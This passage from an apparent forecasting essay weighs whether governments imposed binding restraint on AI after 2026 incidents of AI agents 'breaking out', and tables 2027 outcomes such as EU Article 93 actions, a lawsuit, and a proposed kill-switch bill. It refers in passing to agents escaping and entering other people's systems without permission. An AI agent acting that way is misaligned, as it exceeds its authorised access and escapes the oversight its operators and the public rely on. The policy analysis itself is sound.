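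The prediction of "no adequate restraint" cannot be scored if "adequate" means enough to ensure survival. If it means an Off Switch, restraint in 2026 was plainly inadequate. The most relevant proposal, the House "kill switch" bill, would require leading AI companies to build the switch themselves (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Even if it became law, it would apply only part of the idea, in one country. But optimists did not expect an international Off Switch within five months either, so its absence is almost no evidence for the pessimists' view.

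### What to watch in 2027

The prediction about binding restraint runs until July 21. The end of the year is a sensible second deadline, because courts and regulators are slow.

| Outcome | Check by | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic | January 31 | Almost nothing, since both views expect it |
| A federal law limits how companies train, test or deploy advanced AI, with a provision added because of the break-outs | July 21 | Strong evidence against "no binding restraint" |
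| The Commission makes a company restrict or withdraw a model, citing the break-outs | July 21 | Strong evidence against "no binding restraint" |
| None of the institutions named in the prediction imposes such a limit | July 21 | Modest evidence for it, about 61% from even odds |
| A court bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission | December 31 | Some evidence against it, but the order would be narrow |
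| A Federal Trade Commission order limits how a company tests unreleased models | December 31 | Fairly strong evidence against it |
| Anthropic drops its 14-day wait, or OpenAI stops monitoring its test agents, with no equivalent safeguard | December 31 | Evidence that companies heeded the warning only briefly |
| Agents break out again after staff saw signs and let the work continue | December 31 | Evidence that the company did not learn from July |
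| The United States and China agree to monitor large clusters of AI chips | December 31 | Strong evidence against "no adequate restraint", if pessimists accept the Off Switch as the standard |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29. According to Liu's report, the suit accuses the company of breaking the state's computer-access law and seeks an injunction instead of money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the group wins, the court could impose the first binding restraint that clearly results from the attack, though it would mostly forbid something that many people assume is already illegal.

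The row about restricting or withdrawing a model depends on Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Before the attack, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had already named Article 93 as the earliest plausible source of a government restriction, which is another reason to look for an explicit link between any restriction and the break-outs.

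New York's and Illinois's reporting laws should not count for either side when they take effect in January, because they do not limit development.

A federal law would be the hardest result to interpret. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a national standard for AI. But AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign, so a law that passed because of the new majority might have little to do with Hugging Face. If Congress passes a strict law and Trump vetoes it, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. If they fell short, the prediction would still come true, but we would learn more about one president than about how governments respond to warnings.
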